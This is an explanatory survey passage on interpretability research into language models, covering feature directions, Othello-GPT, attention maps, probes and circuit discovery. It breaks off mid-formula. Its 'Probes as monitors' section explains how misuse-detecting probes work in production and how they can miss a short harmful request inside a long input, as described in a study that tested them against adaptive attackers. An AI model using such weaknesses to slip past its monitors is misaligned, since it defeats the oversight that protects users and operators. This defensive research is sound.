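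Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. In all three languages, the model used many of the same features for smallness and for opposites, along with others specific to the language. Replacing the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" made the model produce a word like "little" in each language. Replacing the features for "small" with features for "hot" made it produce the word for "cold". When whole paragraphs were compared with their translations, the overlap in active features was largest in the middle layers, and it was greater in Haiku than in a smaller model. However, the shared features had stronger direct connections to output words in English than in the other languages.

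### Directions for properties

Many of these experiments depend on reading a property with a linear classifier. The linear representation hypothesis says why this should work. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, divide it into two claims. One is that every feature lies along a single line, so that a direction identifies the feature and the distance along it gives its strength. The other is that an activation $x$ is a sum of a few features from a very large stock:

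$$x = \sum_i f_i\, v_i ,$$

where $v_i$ is the fixed direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is its strength on this input, which is zero for most features. There can be more features than dimensions if their directions overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition.

Transformers plausibly represent properties as directions in the residual stream, because heads and neurons read the stream through dot products and can easily use a property that lies along a direction. One example is the formula for reading an athlete's sport at layer 16. Engels and colleagues list others, including directions for the truth of a statement, latitude and longitude, and a person's year of birth.

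Their own results include exceptions to the first claim. Several models place the days of the week around a circle, with day $\alpha$ near the point $(\cos 2\pi\alpha/7,\ \sin 2\pi\alpha/7)$, which keeps Sunday next to Monday as a straight line would not. They also place the twelve months around a circle. A circle needs two dimensions, and no rotation splits it into two properties that vary independently, as latitude and longitude roughly do. To test whether models use the circle, the researchers gave them questions such as "Two days from Monday is", moved the point on the circle to a different day, and set the rest of the vector to its average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, so a model can have a suitable representation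 without being able to calculate with it.

The circle of days may not represent continuous time. The evidence now favours seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" moved the vector towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle was continuous. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B in *Spokes, not a Ring*. Clock times moved the vector by at most 6.3°, about as far as phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", while neighbouring days were 44–60° apart. Pushing the vector along the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted for a train's departure, but pushing it in a direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one or two hours.

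*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, although it receives tokens and not an image of the page. The model adds up the lengths of the tokens and represents the running count as a position on a curve. The curve bends through several dimensions, which keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable without very long vectors. Attention heads then rotate the curve for the current count relative to the one for the line width, which lets the model estimate how much space is left. Gurnee and colleagues report that the model uses a linear boundary to make the final choice between continuing and breaking the line. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* describes a small transformer that learned a similar task, in which the curve formed abruptly when the model began to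 predict accurately. Ablating the same part of the activations earlier in training had no effect.

### A board inside Othello-GPT

It is hard to say exactly what a model of ordinary text should represent, but a board game has a definite state. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of Othello, in which players place discs on a 64-square board and flip their opponent's. The model predicted each move from a list of the previous ones, such as "E3", without being given the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. A version trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves did almost as well on those games, so the model had not simply memorised games.

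Li and colleagues then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes made errors on 1.7% of squares, against about 25% for the same network with random weights, but linear probes still made errors on about 20%. Nanda and colleagues resolved this apparent counterexample to the linear hypothesis in 2023 by changing the labels. The model represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Because the players alternate, a black disc switches between "mine" and "theirs" every turn, so no single direction can represent "black". With the labels "mine", "theirs" and "empty", linear probes were right more than 99% of the time in the later layers.

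To test whether the model used the board, Li and colleagues changed its activations until the probe read one disc as flipped. They compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could reach. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by just adding the direction for "mine" or "theirs". The model therefore chooses its moves using the information that the probes read.

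### Does a readable state amount to a world model?

A model can represent the current state well but represent the relations between states incorrectly. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa et al., 2024) trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The models nearly always suggested legal turns, and a probe could usually read the current intersection from the activations. But the models often treated two routes to the same intersection differently, even though both should allow the same continuations. The street map that best fitted one model's output contained roads that don't exist, some crossing over others. Forcing a detour on about 1% of turns reduced the share of valid routes from nearly all to about two thirds.

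In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues asked what a trained model carries over to a new task. One transformer predicted the orbits of planets very accurately, but when they fine-tuned it to predict forces, it did not learn Newton's law of gravitation. The formulas that best described its predictions were wrong and differed between samples of solar systems. They also fine-tuned Othello models to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often had the wrong discs but the same legal moves as the true board.

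The Othello result makes sense because a model trained to predict legal moves only has to distinguish boards that allow different moves. This is consistent with the interventions on Othello-GPT, which show that the model uses a representation of the board, but not that it would use it for every new task. A model's failure to transfer to a new task is also weaker evidence that it lacks a representation than it may seem, because further training can teach it a shortcut even when its activations contain better information. Coherence also depends on the training data. The taxi model trained on random walks recovered a far more accurate map than the one trained on shortest routes, and handled detours better. The criticism does succeed against the common inference that a model has a usable map if a probe finds the right intersection 90% of the time.

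### Do different networks arrive at the same representations?

If abstract representations reflect the world more than the details of one training run, networks trained separately should end up with similar ones. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes this. Two models' vectors can have different axes and numbers of dimensions, so the researchers compared relations between inputs instead. They gave language models captions and vision models the matching pictures, then measured how many of each item's nearest neighbours were the same in both models. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 means identical neighbours.

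*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but acknowledges that there is no agreement about what the models converge to. Other tests in 2026 are less favourable. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Gröger and colleagues, showed that larger models can score higher for reasons unrelated to content. Researchers often report the best match over all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the larger models have more chances of a high score. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each score with scores for randomly shuffled items. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), this correction largely removed the trend towards agreement in the overall arrangement of items. The trend towards agreement on nearest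 neighbours remained, although the models didn't agree on how far away those neighbours were.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that applying the correction to the maximum over layers can remove a real trend. They consider overall convergence an open question. So the dispute is now mainly about whether the arrangement as a whole converges, and local agreement has survived the strictest test so far.

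Models may also form similar representations for reasons other than the world they describe. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and found that untrained networks with random weights were more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 against 0.612 on a standard measure of overall similarity. Networks that share an architecture and receive the same inputs resemble each other even before training. The similarity that remained after training was concentrated in the layers that process the input, and was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) points to shared text statistics as another source of similarity. Concepts that tend to appear together clustered reliably in three of the four models it tested, but true synonyms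 with different wording did so in only one.

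## What do attention maps and probes reveal?

Attention maps and probes are two common ways to look inside a transformer without changing it. Both require little extra compute, because the model computes its attention patterns anyway and training a probe takes far less than training the model. People misread both by treating something they can see in the network as the reason for its answer.

### What an attention map displays

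An attention map is a picture of one head's attention pattern on one text. Each row represents an attending token, each column represents a token it can attend to, and darker cells mark larger weights. A 100-token text under a causal mask gives 5,050 weights per head. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 16,128 heads (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025, *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*), so that one text produces more than 81 million weights. In practice, researchers pick a few heads or average over many.

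*Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* lists interpretability among the advantages of attention because the weights show which positions the model treats as relevant. This is a mild version of the tempting assumption that the darkest tokens on an attention map mattered most.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this reading in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly using recurrent networks with a single attention layer. This layer takes a weighted average of the vectors for all the words, and a classifier uses the result. They reasoned that if attention faithfully explains a prediction, heavily weighted words should also count as important on other measures, and moving the weight to different words should change the prediction.

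For the other measures, they deleted each word in turn, or calculated how sensitive the output was to it. They compared the resulting rankings with the attention weights using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, τ averaged about 0.37 for sensitivity and 0.30 for deletion. On newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball, it was between 0.05 and 0.14. In a simpler network without the recurrent part, τ for sensitivity was about 0.65 on both tasks. In a recurrent network, the vector at each word already contains information from the words around it, and Jain and Wallace suspected that this caused the low agreement. Transformers have the same problem. Once the vector at "Jordan" contains information from "Michael", a large weight on that position is a weight on both words.

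Next they changed only the attention weights. In one negative review, the network put a large weight on "waste" and gave a score of 0.01, where 1 means positive. A different set of weights, which emphasised "was", also gave 0.01. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the score by a median of only 0.006. For many texts, they found weights almost as different from the originals as possible that changed the output by no more than 0.01. Medical records that pointed to diabetes were an exception, because a few words in them are decisive and taking the weight off those words did change the prediction.

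Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no trained network had produced these alternative patterns. Jain and Wallace had constructed them separately for each text, bypassing the parameters that normally compute the attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be one explanation without being the only one.

They first checked whether the tasks needed attention. On a task of telling business news from world news, setting all the attention weights equal lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) only from 0.964 to 0.960. Such a task can't be used to test whether attention explains a prediction, since the network does about equally well wherever it attends. For the remaining tasks, they trained a whole second network, the adversary, to match the original's predictions with different attention. The adversary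 did so, but its attention patterns were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found.

The most informative test took weights from one network and imposed them on a simpler one that processes each word on its own. If the weights reflect which words matter, they should help the simpler network too:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Review sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
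| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on every task, and the adversarial weights did much worse on three of the four. So trained attention contains information about which words matter for a task.

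The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirm that very different attention patterns can support the same predictions, and they warn against treating an attention map as the one faithful account of how a network reached its answer. A map may still be a plausible account, which is enough for some purposes. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that this debate rested largely on networks that classify text. Current language models generate text and have many layers of attention heads, so any one map covers a much smaller part of the computation.

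### Large weights on small vectors

A map shows where a head looks but leaves out its OV circuit, and so what it copies. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of what the head actually adds,

$$\lVert a_{ij}\, f(x_j) \rVert, \qquad f(x_j) = W_O W_V\, x_j ,$$

leaving out additive constants. A token with weight 0.9 and a transformed vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.09. A token with weight 0.1 and a vector of length 5 contributes 0.5, over five times as much, though on the map it looks negligible.

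This happens in BERT, an early transformer trained to fill in missing words. Many of its heads put large weights on punctuation and on a separator that marks the end of each passage. Earlier researchers had noticed that changing the weights on the separator hardly affected BERT's predictions. On 992 passages from Wikipedia, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors the heads copy from these tokens are generally small, which cancels out the large weights. Common words also contribute less because their vectors tend to be shorter (a rank correlation of 0.75 between rarity and length), while their attention weights are almost unrelated to frequency. In a German-to-English translation model, taking the lengths into account matched words to their translations more accurately than using the weights alone.

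### Why so much attention falls on uninformative tokens

In language models that generate text, the token that receives the most attention is usually the first one, which is often just a marker for the beginning of the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Barbero and colleagues found that heads giving the first token an average weight of at least 0.8 made up 46% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model.

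Attention maps can show heavy attention to the first token partly because softmax makes the weights in each row sum to 1, so a head can't attend to nothing. One head in Google's Gemma 7B responds when the previous token is an apostrophe. The rest of the time it attends to the first token, whose value vector is the shortest, so it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Someone reading only the map could wrongly conclude that the first token strongly affects the head's output.

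Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that some tasks force this solution. In the task studied, the network must output the average of the preceding tokens' vectors at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. Away from the trigger, any weight on an ordinary token adds some of its content to the output, and the value matrix can't erase that content because the network needs it at the trigger. So as a one-layer network's error approaches zero, nearly all the weight at those positions must go to the first token, which has no content. For deeper networks, the theorem guarantees a sink only at some position in at least one layer. A variant of attention whose weights don't have to sum to 1 solves the task with no weight on the first token.

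Idle heads may also be useful because they limit mixing between positions. Barbero and colleagues argue that too much mixing makes the positions' vectors too similar, especially in deep models and long texts. When they changed a single word in Gemma's input, such as "greatest" to "best", the effect spread much further through the model if they had removed the beginning marker. In small models they trained themselves, sinks hardly formed with texts of 128 tokens but became common with longer ones. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found that sinks also bias some heads towards nearby words. They could suppress sinks without making the model worse at predicting text, so language modelling doesn't seem to require a sink, even if Ran-Milo's task may make one unavoidable.

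Researchers may lose information if they delete sinks from their attention maps. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work suggesting that sinks hold structured information about the whole input and influence what the model generates. Models that process both images and text also form sinks on image patches that show little of interest. A large weight on a token with little meaning of its own may mean that the head is idle or that it is reading a summary stored there, and the map looks the same in both cases.

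### Why a head looks where it does

An attention map also doesn't explain its own pattern. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, approach this by rewriting the vectors at the two positions as sums of features. They find the features with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to describe each activation using a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Suppose the attending position has features with directions $u_a$ and strengths $f_a$, and the other position has features with directions $v_b$ and strengths $g_b$. Before scaling, the attention score is then approximately

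$$\sum_a \sum_b f_a\, g_b \left( u_a^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, v_b \right),$$

plus terms for constants and for whatever the features fail to capture. If two features have strengths 2 and 3 and the bracket for that pair is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. Researchers can list the pairs by size and read off which combinations drew the head to that position.

In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku reads a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later ends at the word "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally" next, and an attention map would show heads at the second "Aunt" attending to "Sally". The list of feature pairs shows that these heads respond to names in general and more specifically to names of aunts and uncles. Earlier heads had marked "Sally" as such a name by connecting features for first names with features for titles like "Aunt" and "Mr.". When Kamath and colleagues removed the features for aunts'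 and uncles' names from what the later heads read at "Sally", the model predicted generic aunts' names instead.

In another example, the model is asked whether a banana is yellow and answers yes. One group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and another group does so when they clash. The researchers had expected the model to recall the colour of bananas and compare it with "yellow", but they found no clear evidence of this. When they replaced a feature for yellow with one for red in the input to these heads, the answer changed to no. The same heads also helped check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

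The method explains scores, but each final weight depends on how a score compares with those at all other positions. Finding out why a head didn't attend to a token still takes manual inspection. The examples also leave out the effect of word order. In a multiple-choice question, the researchers couldn't trace how the model had recognised the correct answer because too much of the relevant activation lay outside their features.

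### How a probe works

To train a probe, a researcher collects inputs with known labels, such as toxic and harmless comments, and runs them through the model without changing its weights. The researcher records the activation vector $x$ at a chosen layer and position for each input. A linear probe then estimates the probability that the label is "toxic" as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}} ,$$

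where the vector $w$ and the number $b$ are the probe's only parameters. If $w \cdot x + b$ is 2, the probability is 0.88. Gradient descent adjusts $w$ and $b$ to give the correct labels high probability, and the researcher measures accuracy on inputs that played no part in training. The vector $w$ is the probe's direction in activation space.

Probes can also predict quantities. The probe then outputs $w \cdot x + b$ directly. Researchers usually report $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true values that the probe accounts for. An $R^2$ of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always guessing the average.

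### Syntax and control tasks

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio popularised linear probes in a 2017 workshop paper, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They trained a separate probe on each layer of image classifiers and found that the categories were easier to separate with a linear classifier in deeper layers.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning used a probe to look for syntax trees in a model's word vectors. A syntax tree directly links words that are grammatically related. In "The dog that chased the cats barks", "dog" is one link from "barks" although four words stand between them. Hewitt and Manning learned a single matrix $B$ such that, for two words with vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$, the squared distance $\lVert B(x_i - x_j) \rVert^2$ approximates the number of links between the words. They could reconstruct much of the tree from BERT's vectors,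 but far less from vectors that did not depend on context.

A good score may reflect what the probe learned more than what the network represents, since a flexible probe with enough examples can memorise answers. Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, also from 2019. Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, for instance "cat" always 7 and "run" always 3. The network can't have learned these labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorising them. They defined selectivity as

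$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A probe that identifies parts of speech with 97% accuracy but also reaches 92% on random labels has a selectivity, the difference between the two scores, of only 5 points. A probe that scores 96% on parts of speech and 70% on random labels has a selectivity of 26 points and is much better evidence about the network. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes tended to be more selective than probes with a hidden layer, which is one reason linear probes became the usual choice.

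### Information that is present but unused

Even a very selective probe can find information that the network never uses. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, demonstrate this on a task where they could write down in advance what a sensible algorithm would compute. Their transformer receives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and has to give that digit of N written in base B:

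$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B .$$

For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, a person would compute 16¹ = 16, divide 255 by 16 to get 15.94, round down to 15, and take the remainder of 15 divided by 16, which is 15. The power, the quotient and the rounded quotient are the candidate intermediate values. The researchers trained three copies of a 10-layer model on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. On combinations of number and base not in the training data, the models got 99.83% of the answers right.

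Linear probes then found all the candidate quantities. The position of the digit D can draw on N and B because they come earlier in the input. At that position, the probe for $B^D$ reached an $R^2$ of 1.00 at layer 0, and the probes for both quotients reached 0.96 at layer 2. The final answer appeared late, at the output positions, with an $R^2$ of 0.94. A linear formula that predicted the same quantities directly from N, B and D reached only 0.25 to 0.50. These results look just like the textbook algorithm carried out in order.

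As a control, Darade and Thorat ran the probes on the same networks before training and could decode some intermediates almost as well as after training. For the quotients at D's position, training closed at most a third of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect one. An untrained network hasn't learned any algorithm, so much of what the probes found came from the architecture and the input encoding.

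The researchers then blocked the output positions from attending to D's position at selected layers:

| Layers blocked | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 99.83% |
| 0 | 99.83% |
| 0–1 | 73.08% |
| 0–2 | 55.85% |
| 4–9 | 99.75% |
| 2–9 | 91.04% |
| 1–9 | 35.06% |
| All | 32.06% |

The output depends most on what it reads at layer 1, before the quotients are easiest to decode. To find out what it reads, the researchers used activation patching at every layer, replacing what the output positions read from D's position with the corresponding vectors from another problem. Vectors from a problem with a different N or B never changed the answer, though they should have if the output were reading a quotient. When the other problem had a different D, the model gave that problem's answer 99.84% of the time. So the output reads only which digit to return, although D's position also contains information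 about quotients that depend on N and B.

A search for the attention connections the model needs gave a consistent result, with N, B and D reaching the output by mostly separate routes. Darade and Thorat don't know how the output positions then combine them, and the model may still compute something like a quotient there. Their result covers only one small model and one route through it, but it is a serious problem for anyone who infers an algorithm from probes alone, because few probing studies have such precise candidates or such high scores. In Othello-GPT, by contrast, interventions supported the probe results.

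### What a probe's direction is made of

Another way to examine a probe is to trace what produces its score. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) do this in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* with an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on the way to an output. Such graphs normally explain the score of the next token, but they use the probe's score $w \cdot x$ as the endpoint instead, then compare the two kinds of graph for the same text.

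For a toxicity probe on Gemma 2 2B, removing the features that appeared only in the probe's graph cut its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing the features that appeared only in the next token's graph changed the token every time but barely changed the probe's score, which was 101.8. The separation was weaker for a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones, where removing the features found only in its graph lowered the score only from 41.9 to 29.8 and changed the next token in a quarter of cases. In Llama 3.2 1B, the same removal had almost no effect on the truth probe's score. The test covers only the next token, so a concept that doesn't affect that token could still affect the rest of the reply.

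The graphs are perhaps most useful for showing what a probe has learned. Much of the toxicity score came from two features in the first layer, one for insults about people's intelligence and one for slurs and strong swearing. The most informative feature for a sentiment probe was about equally active on positive and negative film reviews, so it probably detected that the text was a review. One of the main features behind the truth probe responded to place names, which fits a dataset with many false statements about geography. Palit and colleagues warn that probes can pick up style when it happens to correlate with their labels. A truth probe that relies on place names might do well on its own test set but badly on claims about medicine.

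### Probes as monitors

A company that wants to detect misuse needs the probe to be accurate and cares less about whether the model uses the information. Running the probe also takes very little extra compute, because the model has already computed the activations and the probe adds little more than a dot product. The probe can also detect content that the model's reply wouldn't reveal. Palit and colleagues give the example of a harassment report that quotes an abusive message. The model may continue with a harmless word such as "removed", although its activations register the abuse.

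The main weakness of probes is that they often fail on inputs unlike their training data. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied this at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, using probes meant to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Existing designs performed poorly when moved from short inputs to long ones. If a probe averages its scores over all tokens, a 50-token request in a 50,000-token document is only a thousandth of the tokens averaged, so the probe could miss it. If it takes the highest score instead, every extra token is another chance of a false alarm.

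Kramár and colleagues designed new probes that handle long inputs. The probes needed both this design and training data from a wide range of situations to work across long conversations and against testers who adapted their attacks. Combining probes with language models prompted to classify the text gave the best accuracy while using little compute. Google has since used these findings to deploy misuse probes in public versions of Gemini.

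## How is a circuit found and tested?

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out an identifiable computation, such as copying a name from earlier in a sentence. The components are usually attention heads and MLPs, but they can also be learned features. Some researchers train models with mostly zero weights to make circuits smaller. A connection, or edge, runs from one component to a later one that reads its output from the residual stream. Most work on circuits uses interventions, because probes and attention maps can't establish which connections a model relies on.

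### Ablation and activation patching

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Activation patching on this sentence takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and record the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, for example the same sentence with three unrelated names, and save the activations.
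3. Run the clean prompt again, but replace one head's output with its saved value from the corrupted run, and let everything after it recompute.
4. Measure how much the logit difference has changed.

If the difference falls from 3.5 to 1.5, the model's preference for "Mary" depended heavily on that head's output. Researchers can also do the reverse, putting a clean activation into the corrupted run to see whether it is enough to restore the answer. A variant called path patching changes only what one component passes to another chosen component, which separates a head's direct effect from its effect through other heads.

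Ablation doesn't need a matching corrupted run. Wang and colleagues found that setting activations to zero gave noisy results, so they used averages over sentences with the same template and three unrelated names. The average preserves the information that there is a name at a position, but not which name it is. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) mostly use patching in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, because it gives the component a value that it actually takes on some input. They add that the choice of corrupted prompt largely defines the task. For instance, replacing "John" with a random name tests how the model prefers "Mary" to a random name, not how it works out who receives the drink.

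### Induction heads

Elhage and colleagues first described induction heads in two-layer models without MLPs. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley", whose first two tokens are "Mrs" and "D", and later reaches "Mrs" again. A head in an earlier layer has copied information about "Mrs" into the residual stream at "D". At the second "Mrs", the induction head produces a query that matches this information, attends to "D", and raises the score of "D" as the next token. The same two heads raise the score of B after any sequence of the form A B … A. The mechanism needs two layers because the key at "D" has to contain information about the token before it.

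Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where memorised phrases are no help. The head must attend to the token that followed the current one the last time it appeared, and must raise that token's score. They then proposed that such heads account for most in-context learning, meaning a model's ability to predict tokens late in a text better than early ones. They measured this ability by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th.

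In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models showed neither the rise nor induction heads. The change also made the models worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in the opening of *Harry Potter*, because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

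Two things can appear together because of a third, such as the model learning to combine its layers. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that each head could mix the previous token's key into the current one:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1},$$

where σ(α) is a learned number between 0 and 1. This gives a single layer what it needs for induction. One-layer models now developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. In small models without MLPs, ablating the induction heads removed almost all of it. For their largest models they had no ablations, and only 15 snapshots from training, so the claim that induction heads do most of the work there rests on correlation.

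### Indirect object identification

The sentence about Mary and John is an example of indirect object identification, or IOI. On 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Wang and colleagues started at the logits and used path patching to find the heads that affected them directly, then the heads that affected those, and so on. They ended with 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes:

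| Class | Position where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | "went", after the first "John" | Copies information about "John" to this position |
| Duplicate Token | Second "John" | Attends to the first "John" and passes on its position |
| Induction | Second "John" | Attends to "went" and passes on the same position |
| S-Inhibition | Final "to" | Attends to the second "John" and turns the Name Movers away from both |
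| Name Mover | Final "to" | Attends to "Mary" and raises its score |
| Negative Name Mover | Final "to" | Attends to names and lowers their scores |
| Backup Name Mover | Final "to" | Copies "Mary" if the Name Movers are missing |

The researchers tested each role separately. To check that the three Name Movers copy names in general, they passed names through the heads' OV matrices. The name came out among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. The induction heads help to locate the repeated name here, instead of continuing a pattern as they usually do. Patching in a different position for the first "John" at the Duplicate Token and Induction heads caused at least 88% of the drop caused by the same change at the S-Inhibition heads. Patching in a different name at the same position caused less than 8%. So these heads mainly pass along the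 name's position.

Wang and colleagues then set three tests for the circuit as a whole. Let $F(M)$ be the full model's average logit difference and $F(C)$ the average logit difference when they mean-ablate every head outside circuit $C$. One test, faithfulness, requires $F(M)$ and $F(C)$ to be close. The two values differed by 0.46, so the circuit retained 87% of the model's performance.

A faithful circuit can still leave things out. If a model has two separate mechanisms and either is enough, a circuit containing one of them will pass. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to stay similar after losing the same heads:

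$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \ \text{is small for every set of heads } K \text{ in } C.$$

There are too many sets of heads to test them all. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but a search that added heads one at a time to maximize the gap found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit therefore failed this test. It passed the third test, minimality, which requires that removing each head change the logit difference once some other set of heads has been removed. For some heads, though, the change was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

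A simpler circuit without the Backup and Negative heads had a faithfulness error of 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, but it did worse on completeness when whole classes of heads were removed. Ranking by faithfulness alone would have favoured the less complete circuit.

The explanation also led to a successful prediction. If the model rules out "John" because the name is repeated, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%, while an extra sentence about John lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have made this prediction without knowing the circuit. They left the MLPs unexplained, although the model can't do the task without those after the first layer.

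### Modular addition

The most complete explanation of a circuit comes from a tiny network with an exactly defined task. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. For 100 and 50, the answer is 37.

The network represents each number $a$ as an angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, by storing the sine and cosine of that angle in its embedding. Adding numbers then means adding angles, and going past 113 completes whole turns around the circle. If $\theta$ is the angle for $a$ and $\varphi$ the angle for $b$, the attention heads and MLP combine their sines and cosines through the identity

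$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\,\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\,\sin\varphi$$

and the matching one for sines. The output weights then give each candidate answer $c$ a score proportional to $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. This reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer, because the angle is then a whole number of turns.

The network uses five frequencies, with $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency would work in principle, but the correct answer would win by a tiny margin. With $k$ = 14 alone, the correct answer, 37, scores 1 and the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998. If all five frequencies have equal weight, 37 scores 5 and 45 scores about 1.4.

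Nanda and colleagues found this structure in the weights and then tested it. A formula with only the five cosine terms accounted for 95% of the variation in the logits, and replacing the logits with the formula reduced the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing any one of the five frequencies seriously worsened the model's performance, while removing everything except those five reduced the loss by 70%. When they removed the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines from the MLP's activations, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than guessing at random.

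The circuit also explained grokking, a strange pattern in training. The network was trained on 30% of the possible pairs and quickly memorised them, but its accuracy on the rest jumped only after about 10,000 passes through the data. The researchers measured how well the five frequencies worked on their own and found that the circuit had been growing since about pass 1,400. The jump came later, as a penalty on large weights removed what the network had memorised.

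But a different network can solve the same task in another way. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) trained similar networks, and many of them learned a different procedure, sometimes running several imperfect copies of it in parallel. Small changes in width or in the strength of attention could change which procedure a network learned. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both procedures are versions of one more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem implies, for example, that 8 is the only whole number below 15 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5. Similarly, each group of neurons favours a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and only the right answer is in all the sets. Whether two networks share an algorithm can therefore depend on how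 detailed the description is.

### Automated discovery

Finding these circuits took a lot of manual work, and GPT-2 small has more than 30,000 edges between its heads and MLPs. ACDC, an automated method from 2023, starts at the output and works backwards, removing one edge at a time. If removing an edge changes the output by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC leaves it out. It must run the model separately for every edge.

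Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. If $z$ is an activation and $m$ is the logit difference, the estimated effect of replacing $z$ with its corrupted value $z'$ is

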